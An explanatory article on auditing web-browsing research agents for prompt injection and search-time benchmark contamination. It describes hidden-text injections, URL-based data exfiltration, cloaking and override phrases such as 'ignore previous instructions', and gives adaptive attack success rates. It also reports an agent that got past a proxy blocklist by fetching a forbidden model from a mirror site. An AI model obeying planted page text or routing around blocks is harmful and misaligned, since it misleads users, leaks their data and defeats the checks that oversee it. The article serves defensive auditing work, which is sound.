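# Auditing a Browsing Agent for Prompt Injection: Domains, Queries and Answers

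## What a browsing agent does and what its log records

A browsing agent is a language model that searches the web, opens pages and writes an answer or a report from what it has read. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each offer one under the name Deep Research. According to *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), these products can visit hundreds of pages in minutes or tens of minutes and return a structured report with citations. The agent is convenient because the user doesn't have to read most of those pages, but this also makes it vulnerable, since anyone who can put text on a page the agent is likely to open has some chance of steering the answer.

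Language models have browsed the web since about 2021, when Nakano and colleagues published WebGPT. The term "prompt injection" appeared a year later and referred to text that a user types to override a developer's instructions. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues gave the first account of indirect prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. In this form, the overriding text is in material that the model reads from another source. They demonstrated it on several models, including GPT-4.

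Someone who suspects that an agent's research went wrong in this way usually investigates after the run, which is one complete execution of the agent on one question. They have the answer and may also have the log, which is the ordered record of the run.

### One question through the loop

Suppose a school administrator asks an agent which portable air purifier to buy for a classroom, and mentions the school's confidential budget. The purifier question is the root question, meaning the one the user asked. The agent itself writes every search query that follows.

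The agent normally begins with a plan that splits the question into smaller ones, such as how much air an air purifier must clean per hour, how loud it may be and what replacement filters cost. *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark for research agents inside companies, includes a baseline agent that can either split the question into a few self-contained subqueries or write a detailed plan with areas to investigate, expected sources and criteria for success. The detailed plan is more useful for an audit because an auditor can compare the expected sources with the ones the agent used.

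*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a minimal design in which a search query returns only a list of titles, addresses and short snippets, and the agent uses a separate action to fetch the raw content of a page it picks. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison like the purifier question takes ten or more. Luo and colleagues put the number of retrieval rounds for a full research report in the tens to hundreds.

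All this text soon fills much of the model's context (the text it can draw on when generating its next words), so agents take notes. One agent described in *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) has a summary action, in which the model writes down the parts of its plan, queries and results that it selects as important. The summary updates the history used in later turns. A claim from the third page can therefore still influence the thirtieth step, in the agent's own wording, after the page itself is no longer in the context.

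Suppose one of the pages mentions ozone, which some purifiers give off. The plan had nothing about ozone, but the agent now issues a follow-up query about it, as a good researcher would. Luo and colleagues point out that what the agent has read therefore determines what it looks for next, so a page can set the direction of the research as well as supply facts. The page in this example is honest, but a planted page could redirect the agent in the same way.

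When the agent stops searching, it writes the report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis* expresses this last step as

r = f_θ(q, D), with D = {d₁, …, dₙ},

where q is the question, D the pool of evidence the agent has collected, θ the model's parameters and r the report. The auditor knows q and can often run the same model again, which leaves D as the part that an outsider can touch. The notation does hide one difficulty. D is not fixed in advance, and the seventh document may be in the pool only because of something in the third. If the third was planted, deleting it from the finished pool does not give back the run that would have happened without it.

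### Orders and false claims

Indirect prompt injection is text planted in content an agent reads that instructs it to do something its user did not ask for. For example, a purifier review might include a line in white letters on a white background telling any AI assistant to recommend a certain brand and leave out the competitors. A human visitor would see only blank space, but the model would receive the line with the rest of the page, in the same stream of text as its legitimate instructions.

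Instruction-free manipulation supplies false or slanted claims for the agent to accept, without giving it any orders. For example, someone falsely posts on a parents' forum that the best-rated purifier went off the market last spring after a fire. An agent that reads the post and drops the purifier from its shortlist is weighing the evidence, as the administrator wanted. Such a post is hard for detectors of injected text to catch because nothing in its wording separates it from an honest mistake. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of web pages with injections mostly found on live sites, counts a page as attacked only if it contains an instruction that tries to draw the agent away from its task, so the forum post falls outside its definition.

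One of the three outcomes an audit looks for is a hijacked task, in which the agent abandons the root question or does something else alongside it. The user may see only a plausible summary, because the injected text can also include an instruction to finish the original task.

The agent may also send data out. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how this usually happens. Requesting a web address sends the whole address to the site, whose owner can read it in the server's records. If a planted page gets the agent to load an image whose address contains the school's budget, the budget is sent to the site hosting the image, and the chat may show no sign of it. Search queries can leak data in the same way, and OpenAI applies its check for outgoing conversation data to searches in Deep Research as well as to page visits.

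The remaining outcome is a changed conclusion, where the agent recommends a purifier that it would not have recommended in a clean run (one with no planted content). This can happen without any odd actions in the log.

### Exposure, citation and changed conclusion

Exposure occurs when the agent receives planted content, whether or not the content has any effect. It is easy to confuse with citation, and commercial tools report the two separately only if the developer requests it. In OpenAI's search tool, citations show the most relevant references, while a separate field lists every address the model consulted. That list is often longer, so an auditor who counts only citations will undercount exposure.

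Citation is also poor evidence of influence. The purifier report may cite the forum thread for a remark about noise, or mention the fire story in order to reject it. A page can influence the report without being cited. If the agent believes the fire story and leaves the machine out without saying so, the report contains no sentence that would need a citation. A citation may not even support the sentence it follows. Luo and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Liu and colleagues that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences in answers from generative search engines. Those systems are older than today's agents, so the figure has probably changed.

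An earlier survey, *Deep Research* (2025), treats "web exploration" as one stage of an agent's work. Luo and colleagues split it into retrieval and evidence integration because they consider fetching bad content and relying on it to be different failures. The split matters to an auditor because the log shows which content the agent was exposed to, while the answer shows what it cited. Neither shows whether the bad content changed the agent's conclusion. To determine that, someone has to produce the answer the agent would have given without that content and compare the two.

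### What the log has to hold

| Field | What an auditor cannot check without it |
|---|---|
| Time of each step | Whether someone edited a page before or after the agent read it; which page came just before a strange query |
| Query text | Whether the searches drifted from the root question; whether private details left in a search |
| Result addresses with rank | Whether the search engine offered a planted page that the agent passed over; whether the agent skipped better-placed results to reach it |
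| Address opened, and how the agent came by it | Whether the address came from the user, a search result or a link on another page, or whether the model composed it |
| Stored copy of the page | What the agent read |
| Tool calls, with their contents | Whether the agent did anything besides read, such as fill in a form or send a message |
| Answer with citations | Whether the conclusion moved, and which sources the agent credits for it |
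| Model version | Whether a rerun differs because of the page or because the provider changed the model |

Real logs are less complete than this. OpenAI's tool records three actions (searching, opening a page and searching within a page), but according to its documentation, the search entry "usually (but not always)" includes the queries. Anthropic's search tool returns the address, title and age of every result, but encrypts the text, which is passed back to the model in later turns. Only the passages that the model cites appear in plain text. The customer therefore can't read text that the agent saw but didn't cite, which makes it harder to investigate exposure without citation. Developers can also choose to omit search results from the response once the model's own code has processed them.

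Page fetches leave a better record. The documentation for Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* shows results that include the page's address, full text and time of retrieval. But the text may come from a cache and be older than the live page, and the tool cuts off pages that exceed a length limit. In the tool's newer version, the model can also write code that filters a page before the text reaches its context. Chen and colleagues note that converting a page from one format to another, such as from HTML to a screenshot, can remove or alter an injection. An auditor needs a copy of the text that reached the model, ideally with the raw page beside it.

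The log should have a separate entry for how the agent got each address, because an address can carry stolen data. Anthropic's fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or in earlier results. This restriction is meant to stop a model from composing an address that contains secrets. An auditor can therefore check that every page opened traces back to an earlier line of the log, though passing this check doesn't prove that no data was stolen. In July, Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these attacks closely, reported that the researcher Ayush Paul had found a flaw in the design.

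OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address already appears in an index of the public web, built without access to anyone's conversations. It argues against relying on a list of trusted domains because strict lists raise frequent false alarms, which lead people to click through warnings, and because a trusted site may redirect the visitor elsewhere. Because of redirects, the log should record both the address the agent requested and the one where it ended up.

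### The page a reviewer sees later

The log needs a stored copy of each page as well as its address, because a reviewer who opens the address may see a different page from the one the agent received. A site's owner can have the server send one page to people and another to agents, a practice called cloaking that search engines have long fought. SPLX, a security firm, ran controlled tests in which a site recognised AI crawlers and served them altered content. The Hacker News (2025) reported the finding in October of that year and described the check as trivial, because the site just looks at the user-agent string, the name that a browser or crawler gives with each request.

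*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) lists other signs that a visitor is an agent: traces of browser-automation software, requests from data centres rather than home connections, and mouse movements a person wouldn't make. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) studies how to tell agents apart by the timing of their traffic and the technical details of their connections. The purpose is to protect sites from unauthorised scraping, but an attacker can use the same methods.

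Zychlinski also ran a small test on an internal website he built with a page of software documentation. When the server recognised an agent, it sent a version of the page that demanded a secret key from the user's machine as "authentication". The attack worked on the coding tool Cursor with all three models he tried (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro). He gives no number of runs, and the models date from 2025, so the test shows that the attack can work but gives little evidence of how often. For an auditor, the more lasting finding is that a person visiting the same address saw ordinary documentation.

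A reviewer can sometimes check what the agent saw by posing as the agent and fetching the page again. *The Chameleon Attack* (2020), a study of deceptive social media posts, describes older forms of cloaking that depend on the visitor's network address or the time of the visit. Posing as the agent doesn't help when the cloaking depends on time. The traditional countermeasure is to fetch the page several times under different identities and compare the copies. Differences between them are strong evidence of cloaking, though identical copies do little to rule it out.

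The reviewer also has to know which crawler to imitate when fetching a page again. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) used unique marker strings on test websites to trace which crawlers supply which chatbots. ChatGPT's material came through OpenAI's declared crawler, Claude's came through the crawler of the search engine Brave, and some other systems fetched pages under generic names. A page can also change for innocent reasons, such as a moderator deleting a forum post.

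### Auditing and filtering

A filter examines pages before the agent reads them and blocks those that look malicious. An audit uses the agent's searches, tool calls and answer to infer whether something steered it. The two can give different results for the same page. Chen and colleagues found that some models identify an injection when asked to classify a page but still follow the same injection during a task, so a correct warning in the log does not show that the agent resisted.

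Two numbers describe how well any such check works. The detection rate is the share of manipulated runs it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean runs it flags.

Filters have the same two rates per page, but false alarms accumulate over a run that opens many pages. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the best general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged between 13.82% and 15.10% of clean pages, depending on the page format. A small detector that the team trained for the task wrongly flagged 1.35% to 7.40%. If a run opens ten clean pages and errors on different pages are independent, which is only approximately true, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 78% at a rate of 14% per page and about 13% at 1.35%. The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on the base rate, the share of all runs that are in fact manipulated.

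## Which pages count as suspicious, and how common they are

A suspicious page is one that a rule, a detector or a reviewer has flagged because it may contain planted content. The flag doesn't prove that the agent obeyed the page or that the page's author meant harm. Flagging cuts a log of several hundred pages down to a list that a person can read. The length of that list depends on how many suspicious pages there are and how well the flagging works. Several teams published large-scale measurements of both in 2026.

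### Counting injections on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half held 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They took typical injection phrases from earlier research, such as "ignore previous instructions", and expanded the list to 3,963 phrases by swapping in synonyms. The search produced 27,860 matches. Two reviewers sorted these, mostly in groups, to separate text addressed to a machine from text that only quotes or explains an injection. The reviewers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

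That is about one page in 124,000, or one host in 87,000. An agent that opened a hundred pages at random would encounter an injection in fewer than one run in a thousand. But agents don't open pages at random, and the rate varies across the web. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites and much higher ones beyond rank 100,000. Shopping sites and job listings had higher rates even among some of the more popular sites, so a question about air purifiers leads an agent to riskier sites than a question about banking would.

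A few sites also account for many of the pages. One template, which asks for a story on some topic, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Site operators placed 80.6% of the injections, and 220 (1.8%) came from visitors' comments and posts.

The team treats its count as a lower bound. A phrase list misses injections in unusual wording, in most languages other than English, or inside images. Common Crawl would also miss pages that servers send only to particular AI agents.

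Google scanned the same archive for its April 2026 post *AI threats in the wild*, using monthly editions of 2 to 3 billion pages each. It searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model classify the intent of each match, and finished with a human review. It found 32% more in the malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. This figure is hard to interpret because the post gives no absolute counts and doesn't explain whether Google adjusted for the varying size of the editions. The malicious category also covers only data theft and the destruction of files. Pages that try to get a business recommended are in a separate category, so the 32% may leave out the pages most likely to change a purifier recommendation.

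An auditor would learn more from a count of the pages that agents actually open. Chen and colleagues collected about 1.15 million injection candidates from pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. They did not publish the total number of pages the agent read, so readers cannot calculate a rate from their data.

### What human readers cannot see

To study the injections themselves, Khodayari and colleagues added cases from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387. About 70% of these were in places a browser never displays, such as response headers (technical lines a server sends before a page), comments in the page's code, and structured data meant for search engines.

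In January 2026 the team opened the pages with the other 4,608 injections in a browser. Of these, 2,703 were hidden, 236 were visible, 1,583 had disappeared, and 86 were on pages that didn't load. The paper's overall figure of 87% invisible is a share of all injections, including the missing ones. Of the injections whose visibility the team could determine, about 98% were invisible.

Pages most often hid text by giving it nearly the same colour as its background (2,397 cases). They also covered it with another element (1,860), placed it outside the visible window (1,802) or shrank it to a pixel or less (1,358). Many pages combined several of these methods.

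Slightly more than half of the injections, 7,887, were in headers. If an agent's fetch tool passes on only the text of a page, these injections never reach the model, so they can't affect the run, even though a scan would count the page as injected.

Injections can also last a long time. Of the pages that had an injection in October 2025 and an older copy in the Internet Archive, 65.8% already had an injection a year earlier. But about a third of the injections in displayed parts of pages were gone three months after the crawl. Some had been in job advertisements that expired, and a few sites may have shown the team's automated browser a different page. A reviewer who checks the live pages three months later will therefore miss many of these injections.

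### Pranks, notices and attacks

Khodayari and colleagues grouped the injections by meaning and labelled each group by hand. One injection can have several aims, so the counts below add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim | Injections | Typical request | What it could do to a research run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the system | 8,894 | Return random numbers or nonsense | Spoil the agent's notes on that page |
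| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | Do not train on this text | Make the agent drop a source |
| Expose AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the reply | Leave a stray word in the answer |
| Override with no clear purpose | 2,632 | Ignore earlier instructions and do another task | Varies |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | Trust only this page; write only a positive review | Change the conclusion |
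| Steal data | 13 | Reveal hidden instructions or secrets | Leak private details |

The reputation row is the main concern for research, and it makes up about a tenth of the total. It includes 542 injections that demand a citation, but 541 of them come from a single template on one site.

The largest row is hard to classify. A site operator who asks scrapers for random numbers may be joking or may be fed up with scrapers. Khodayari and colleagues list this as an offensive use, but they also find that most injections are part of a conflict between site owners and automated data collection. Google also classifies pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries and attempts to deter agents separately from malicious cases.

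Security companies tend to describe what they find in more serious terms. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani, a researcher at the security firm Forcepoint, presents ten injections from live sites. Some look like attempted crimes. One instructs an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another directs it to a donation link. But one of the ten calls for a poem about corn, and another for repeated mentions of cows. A third instructs the model to refuse to answer, and its label in the page's code includes the words "AI funnies". Sewani thinks the label is meant to mislead anyone who inspects the code, but the injection may really be a joke. He also takes shared wording across sites as a sign of organised tooling, though people copying a joke from one another would produce the same pattern. Khodayari and colleagues found even more reuse, with 54 templates covering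 95% of their injections, but they note that their data doesn't show coordination.

*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, sorts injections more usefully, by the harm they would do if they worked. It rates playful and protective injections as low severity, skewed reviews as medium, fraud as high, and destroyed data or leaked secrets as critical. Its main case is a scam advertisement for military glasses, on a page with 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this worked against a deployed ad-checking system.

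Unit 42's own article opens with an instruction for AI agents to treat its contents as educational and not to follow the commands below. The instruction is harmless, but the page is full of quoted attacks and could easily appear in the log of an agent researching prompt injection.

### How a page gets flagged

The simplest check is to search pages for a list of phrases used in injections, but people who write about injections use the same phrases. Fewer than half of the matches that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl were injections. Google and Sewani had the same problem, with false alarms that included research papers and security blogs.

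A second kind of rule flags hidden text. Most known injections are invisible, so hidden text is a good clue, but legitimate pages also hide text, such as labels for screen readers and security tokens in form fields. Thresholds are also a matter of judgement. Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden by colour when its contrast ratio fell below 4.5, the usual accessibility minimum for ordinary text, so a legitimate page with pale grey text could also be flagged.

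Trained classifiers and language-model judges look at wording and context as well. A classifier learns from labelled examples, whereas a judge is a general-purpose model prompted to decide whether a page contains an injection. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models on 14,719 synthetic web pages, some clean and some with an injection. They modelled the pages on material fetched by a browser agent with millions of users, and added harmless hidden elements to both kinds of page. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacked pages a detector flags and the share of clean pages it passes. Random guessing gives 50%.

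The models averaged 90.2% on pages without harmless look-alikes and 81.2% on pages with three. They averaged 84.9% on blunt commands and 74.6% on instructions disguised as routine business text. They also did better on injections in hidden parts of a page than on ones worked into visible text, with footers and table cells the hardest. Detectors therefore work better on the kind of injection that the web scans mostly found than on the kind that a careful attacker would write.

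A detector can also score well without recognizing injections. If the attacked pages in a collection are mostly shops and the clean ones mostly news, it can learn to tell shops from news. Chen and colleagues built BrowseSafe++ to prevent this. Each of its 38,675 entries is a pair of pages that differ only in whether the injection is present. In 32,187 pairs the injection comes from a live website, and the rest reuse injections from BrowseSafe. A language model rewrote the surrounding pages to remove private details but left the injections unchanged.

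The team trained a small text detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on these pairs. For an attacked page x⁺ and its clean twin x⁻, training minimises

L = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻)),

where f(x) is the detector's score for a page. The two BCE terms (binary cross-entropy) penalise a wrong label on either page. The last term, with weight λ, penalises the detector when the attacked page doesn't outscore its twin by a margin of about m. Topic and style are the same on both pages, so they can't produce that margin, and the detector has to find it in the injection.

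The paper reports accuracy A and the false-positive rate (FPR). Half of the 18,350 test pages contain an injection, so the detection rate is 2A − 1 + FPR. The table shows this rate for pages in HTML and in Markdown, a plain text format that many agents use.

| Detector | HTML: attacks caught | HTML: clean pages flagged | Markdown: attacks caught | Markdown: clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
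| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% | 94% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 97% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% | about 77% | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% | 94% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% | 16% | 6.5% |

Haiku 4.5 catches nearly every attack, but only because it flags most pages, which makes its warnings almost useless to an auditor. Opus 5.5 flags too few pages and misses about a fifth of the attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard has the best balance between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms, but it was trained on pages from the same collection, while the other models were given only a prompt.

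The way the team chose its injections probably inflates the detection rates of all the strong detectors. A page from the live web entered the pool only if a classifier had flagged it or it matched one of 25 text patterns. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash then each voted twice on whether the page contained an injection, and it stayed if at least four of the six votes were yes. Only 5.3% of the distinct candidates passed, so the first stage let through many false alarms. The test also lacks injections that these models tend to overlook, so a detection rate of 98% applies only to injections that other models had already recognised.

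Page format also affects detection. Chen and colleagues confirmed that each injection survived conversion to Markdown, but the share of attacks caught fell by 14 to 16 percentage points after conversion for some types, including attempts to override a user's preferences. It fell by only about 4 points for blunt "ignore previous instructions" attacks. An auditor who can store both versions of a page should run the detector on both, although this produces more false alarms.

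### How often the injections work

Most injections on the web fail. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% with plain text, which removes the signs that an instruction was hidden, and 1.1% with full HTML. Errors explain some of that difference, because about a fifth of the HTML runs ended in one, mainly on pages too long for the model. Each run was also a single summary, and a long research run gives an injection more chances to have an effect.

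Chen and colleagues, several of whom work at Perplexity, tested newer models as agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections achieved the attacker's goal on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. The team then simulated a much stronger attacker, who sees how the agent responded to each failed attempt, has other language models rewrite the injection, and tries up to 64 times in total. This attacker succeeded on 30.66% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% with GPT-5.5 and 92.87% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

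Those percentages are the share of tasks on which at least one of the 64 attempts worked, not the risk of a single page visit. An ordinary site owner can't see how a stranger's agent responds, but could practice attacks on a copy of the same product. The breakdown by goal is bad news for research in particular, because the models were worse at keeping a page's instructions out of their answers than at refusing to act on them. When the attacker only wanted to change the answer, the success rate was 40.57% against Sonnet 5 and 81.43% against GPT-5.5. When the goal required a change outside the answer, such as altering a file, the rates were 7.90% and 28.52%.

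Success rates also depend on what counts as success. On 19.74% of pages in a separate test, Sonnet 5 followed an injection it had flagged, although the original injections achieved their goal against it on only 2.05% of tasks. The first figure comes from another model, which judged whether the agent's response or tool calls had followed the injection, and the second from a program that checked whether the attacker's complete goal had been achieved. Only the first counts partial obedience, which probably explains much of the gap. Partial obedience matters to an auditor because following even part of a planted recommendation can bias a report.

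### Pages with no instruction to find

All these checks look for instructions to a machine, so they aren't designed to flag the forum post about the purifier fire. Better training on the same labels wouldn't help, which is one reason text-based detectors do badly on planted forum comments. If one of the clean twins in BrowseSafe++ contains a false claim, the detector learns to classify that claim as clean.

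Someone has to compare the post with other sources to establish that it is false. Before that, they need a reason to pick it out of a log that doesn't depend on its wording. For example, the agent might have gone to a parents' forum when its plan called for manufacturers' specifications and laboratory tests.

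## Inspecting unexpected domains: audits of search agents' logs

An auditor can pick out a page by its address without judging its wording. The best-documented audit of this kind looked for agents that had found the answers to their test questions on the web, and it involved no attacker.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are public, so an agent searching for help with a question may find the question and its answer together. Han and colleagues (2025) called this search-time contamination, and looked for it by checking whether agents had retrieved pages from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a finer method in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* and applied it mainly to medical questions. Like them, someone investigating an injection has to find the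 step at which unwanted material entered the run and then work out whether it affected the answer.

### Three levels of contamination

Wang and colleagues classify each step of a run by how much the agent received. At the lowest level, benchmark metadata leakage, a search returns an address that points to a benchmark or exam material, but the agent hasn't opened the page yet. They detect this by comparing every returned address with a list of patterns. The patterns are hosts (such as Hugging Face, GitHub and the flashcard site Quizlet), the names of the benchmarks, and a few single words such as "quiz", "question" and "test".

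The next level is question-context leakage, where the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording, or very specific context for it, but not the answer. The team measures

overlap = (length of the longest unbroken string shared by page and question) / (length of the question).

Dividing by the question's length makes long and short questions comparable, and a value near 1 means the page reproduces almost the whole question. The measure works for copied questions. The definition also covers articles that a question writer paraphrased, but the measure would probably miss those.

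The highest level, explicit answer leakage, means that the page contains both the question and its correct answer. String matching can't establish that the two belong together, so a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, classifies the page. Its instructions require long verbatim stretches of the question with the correct answer explicitly attached. A similar case about a patient of a different age doesn't count, and neither does a clinical guideline from which a reader could deduce the answer.

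The team checked this judge against human labels. On the first 160 questions of the Medbullets benchmark, the judge found 83.3% of the leaks and raised no false alarms. The 83.3% is based on very few cases, since the judge flagged only ten steps in all of Medbullets. On the MedQA benchmark, reviewers looked only at the steps the judge had flagged and confirmed about 95% of them.

An injection audit can go through the same levels: an odd address among the search results, then an opened page with text aimed at an AI agent, then a page whose claim or command shows up in the answer. A benchmark auditor can search for the known question and correct answer, but an injection auditor usually doesn't know what the attacker wanted, so they have to start from the agent's answer and look for the page that supplied each doubtful claim.

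### How often the agents found the answers

Most of the results concern Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba. The team chose it because it is cheap to run and exposes its full log, including queries, opened pages, notes and reasoning. The agent answered 6,803 questions from six benchmarks. The shares below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Benchmark | Questions | Search returned a flagged address | Agent opened a page with the answer | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Accuracy on leaked questions |
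|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% | 97% |
| MMLU (medical part) | 544 | 29.8% | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% | 98% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% | 95% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% | 74% |
| HLE-149 (biology and chemistry) | 149 | 48.3% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% | 100% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% | 89% |

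The address check flagged 48% of all questions, but the agent found a leaked answer on only 9%. About four out of five flagged questions had no leak that the judge could find, and outside MedMCQA it was more than nine out of ten. This is probably due in part to broad patterns such as "test", which also matches an address about a blood test. Matches also accumulate over a run, so on MedQA nearly a third of the questions had at least one match, even though only about one step in ten matched a pattern.

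The list can also miss sites where leaks occur. The published counts include leaks only on questions where an address matched the list, so they don't measure leaks on sites missing from it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such sites exist and that their figures may be too low.

### What the leaks did to the scores

The paper reports that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. This appears to be the gap on HLE-149 between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on the 77 with no flagged address (20.8%). That comparison assumes that the two sets of questions are equally hard. Leaks can't explain the whole gap, because the agent opened a page with the answer on only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most about two percentage points. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on questions with flagged addresses, perhaps because it searches longer when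 a question is hard and so is more likely to encounter a flagged address.

The step-by-step data are more convincing. The team compared the agent's tentative answer at the step where a leak occurred with its answer one step later. The share of correct answers rose from 7.69% to 89.74% across 39 such steps on MedQA, and from 19.25% to 79.45% across 769 steps on MedMCQA. Steps with no tentative answer counted as wrong, which lowers the "before" figures, but the increase is still large. After flagged addresses alone, the share of correct answers fell on all six benchmarks.

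Wang and colleagues also fitted a Cox model, which medical researchers use to study how soon an event happens. Here the event is the agent's first correct answer:

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + β₃x₃(t)).

The hazard h(t) is the chance that the agent becomes correct at step t, given that it wasn't correct before, and h₀(t) is that chance with no contamination. Each x switches from 0 to 1 once the agent has encountered the corresponding level of contamination. A leaked answer multiplies the hazard by exp(β₃). Estimates of this factor ranged from 2.20 on Medbullets to 8.92 on HLE-149, though the HLE-149 estimate has a confidence interval from 2.46 to 32.35. The corresponding factor for flagged addresses was below 1 on five benchmarks.

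In a separate model covering four benchmarks, an agent that had seen the question's text on a page was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to find the answer at a later step. An auditor who finds a partial match therefore has reason to keep reading the log.

Commercial agents don't show most of their logs, so the team matched questions against the pages these agents had visited and confirmed the leaks by hand. On the first 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research opened a page with the question and answer 60 times, Step Deep Research 9 times and Valyu never. Gemini scored 99% with search and 97% without it, so it had almost no room to improve. Reporting only the 60% exposure rate would therefore misrepresent how much the leaks influenced its score.

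Valyu's clean record came from its choice of sources. It appears to rely on curated collections such as PubMed, an index of medical papers. Restricting sources this way protects an agent only from material outside them. When the team gave Valyu 100 questions from a benchmark built on PubMed abstracts, it found most of the answers (78% in the paper's main text, 65% in its appendix).

### Proxy logs and word overlap

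A log written by the agent's own software can omit what the agent does through code, such as downloading a file with a script. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) avoided this by sending all internet traffic through a proxy, a server that sits between the agent and the web. They gave ten models large batches of data to label and let them build their own tools. The proxy recorded each request and blocked addresses that hosted the correct labels or models trained on them.

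The team expected its blocklist to have gaps, so a second agent audited all 60 runs, with access to the proxy log, the full record of reasoning and tool calls, and the files left behind. It could label a run clean, contaminated or in need of human review. A run that had accessed forbidden material didn't count as contaminated if the second agent was certain that the material had played no part in the final answers.

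The judge found 59 runs clean and one contaminated. In the contaminated run, GLM 5.3 Flash hit a block on Hugging Face and downloaded a detector, partly trained on the benchmark, from a mirror site called ModelScope. The agent mentioned this in its closing summary, which made the case easy to catch. The judge also ran on GLM 5.3 Flash, and the paper gives no detection rate for it, so the 59 clean verdicts are weaker evidence than the one positive. Looking for suspiciously good results would have missed the contaminated run, which scored 0.857 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a clean run by Claude Opus 5 scored 0.925.

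Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Agent2World*, used a much simpler test. Their agent searches the web for background knowledge and then writes a program that simulates an environment. For each task, they split the retrieved text and the reference solution at every space, and flagged the task if the two shared ten consecutive pieces. They found no match in 151 tasks. The team had already blocked the benchmarks' own pages and code, so the agent couldn't reach the most obvious sources.

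The overlap check is quick and reproducible, but it finds only exact matches. In a program, renaming a variable breaks the run of ten, and so does writing "x = 1" instead of "x=1". Requiring a shorter run produces false alarms. *MidTool* (2026) describes a similar scan of training data against three benchmarks, with a lowered length threshold. The scan flagged fewer than 20 items, all of them ordinary technical documentation. In an injection audit, checking for overlap between a page and the agent's answer quickly finds copied sentences, but an agent misled by a false claim will usually restate it in different words, which the check misses.

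### From a new domain to a page worth reading

Blocklists and address patterns depend on someone having thought of the site in advance. In a novelty check, the auditor instead lists the domains the agent normally uses and looks for any others.

The first step is to reduce each address to its registrable domain, the part that a person or company can register. Both shop.example.co.uk and www.example.co.uk become example.co.uk. Without this step, every new subdomain of a familiar site would look like a new site. Software usually does this with the Public Suffix List, a maintained list of endings, such as .co.uk, under which people register names. The list also treats some hosting services as endings, so two customers' sites count as separate domains, but it can't separate two authors who publish under different paths on one domain.

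The auditor then compares each domain with a reference window, a past period whose runs are treated as normal. The window should contain similar questions, since a medical journal is normal for a query about a drug but odd for one about a purifier. The window goes out of date over weeks as users' interests and the agent's search engine change.

Novelty is common in honest research. Take an invented example in which 12% of the pages fetched in clean runs are on domains that don't appear in the reference window. If fetches are independent, a clean run of 40 fetches meets at least one new domain with probability

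1 − 0.88⁴⁰ ≈ 0.994.

The check would flag about 99% of clean runs, with an average of 4.8 new domains in each.

Tracing how the agent reached an unexpected domain narrows down the possible explanations. For each new domain, the auditor searches the earlier lines of the log for the address. It may come from the user's message, a search result, an ordinary link on a page, or page text that tells the reader to visit it. If the address doesn't appear earlier, the model either remembered it from training or composed it. Redirects need a separate label.

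Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in clean runs 90% of fetches to new domains come from search results, 9% come from links, and 1% come from page text or have no earlier source in the log.

| What the check flags | Share of clean fetches | Expected per run of 40 | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new domain | 12% | 4.8 | 99% |
| New domain that didn't come from a search result | 1.2% | 0.48 | 38% |
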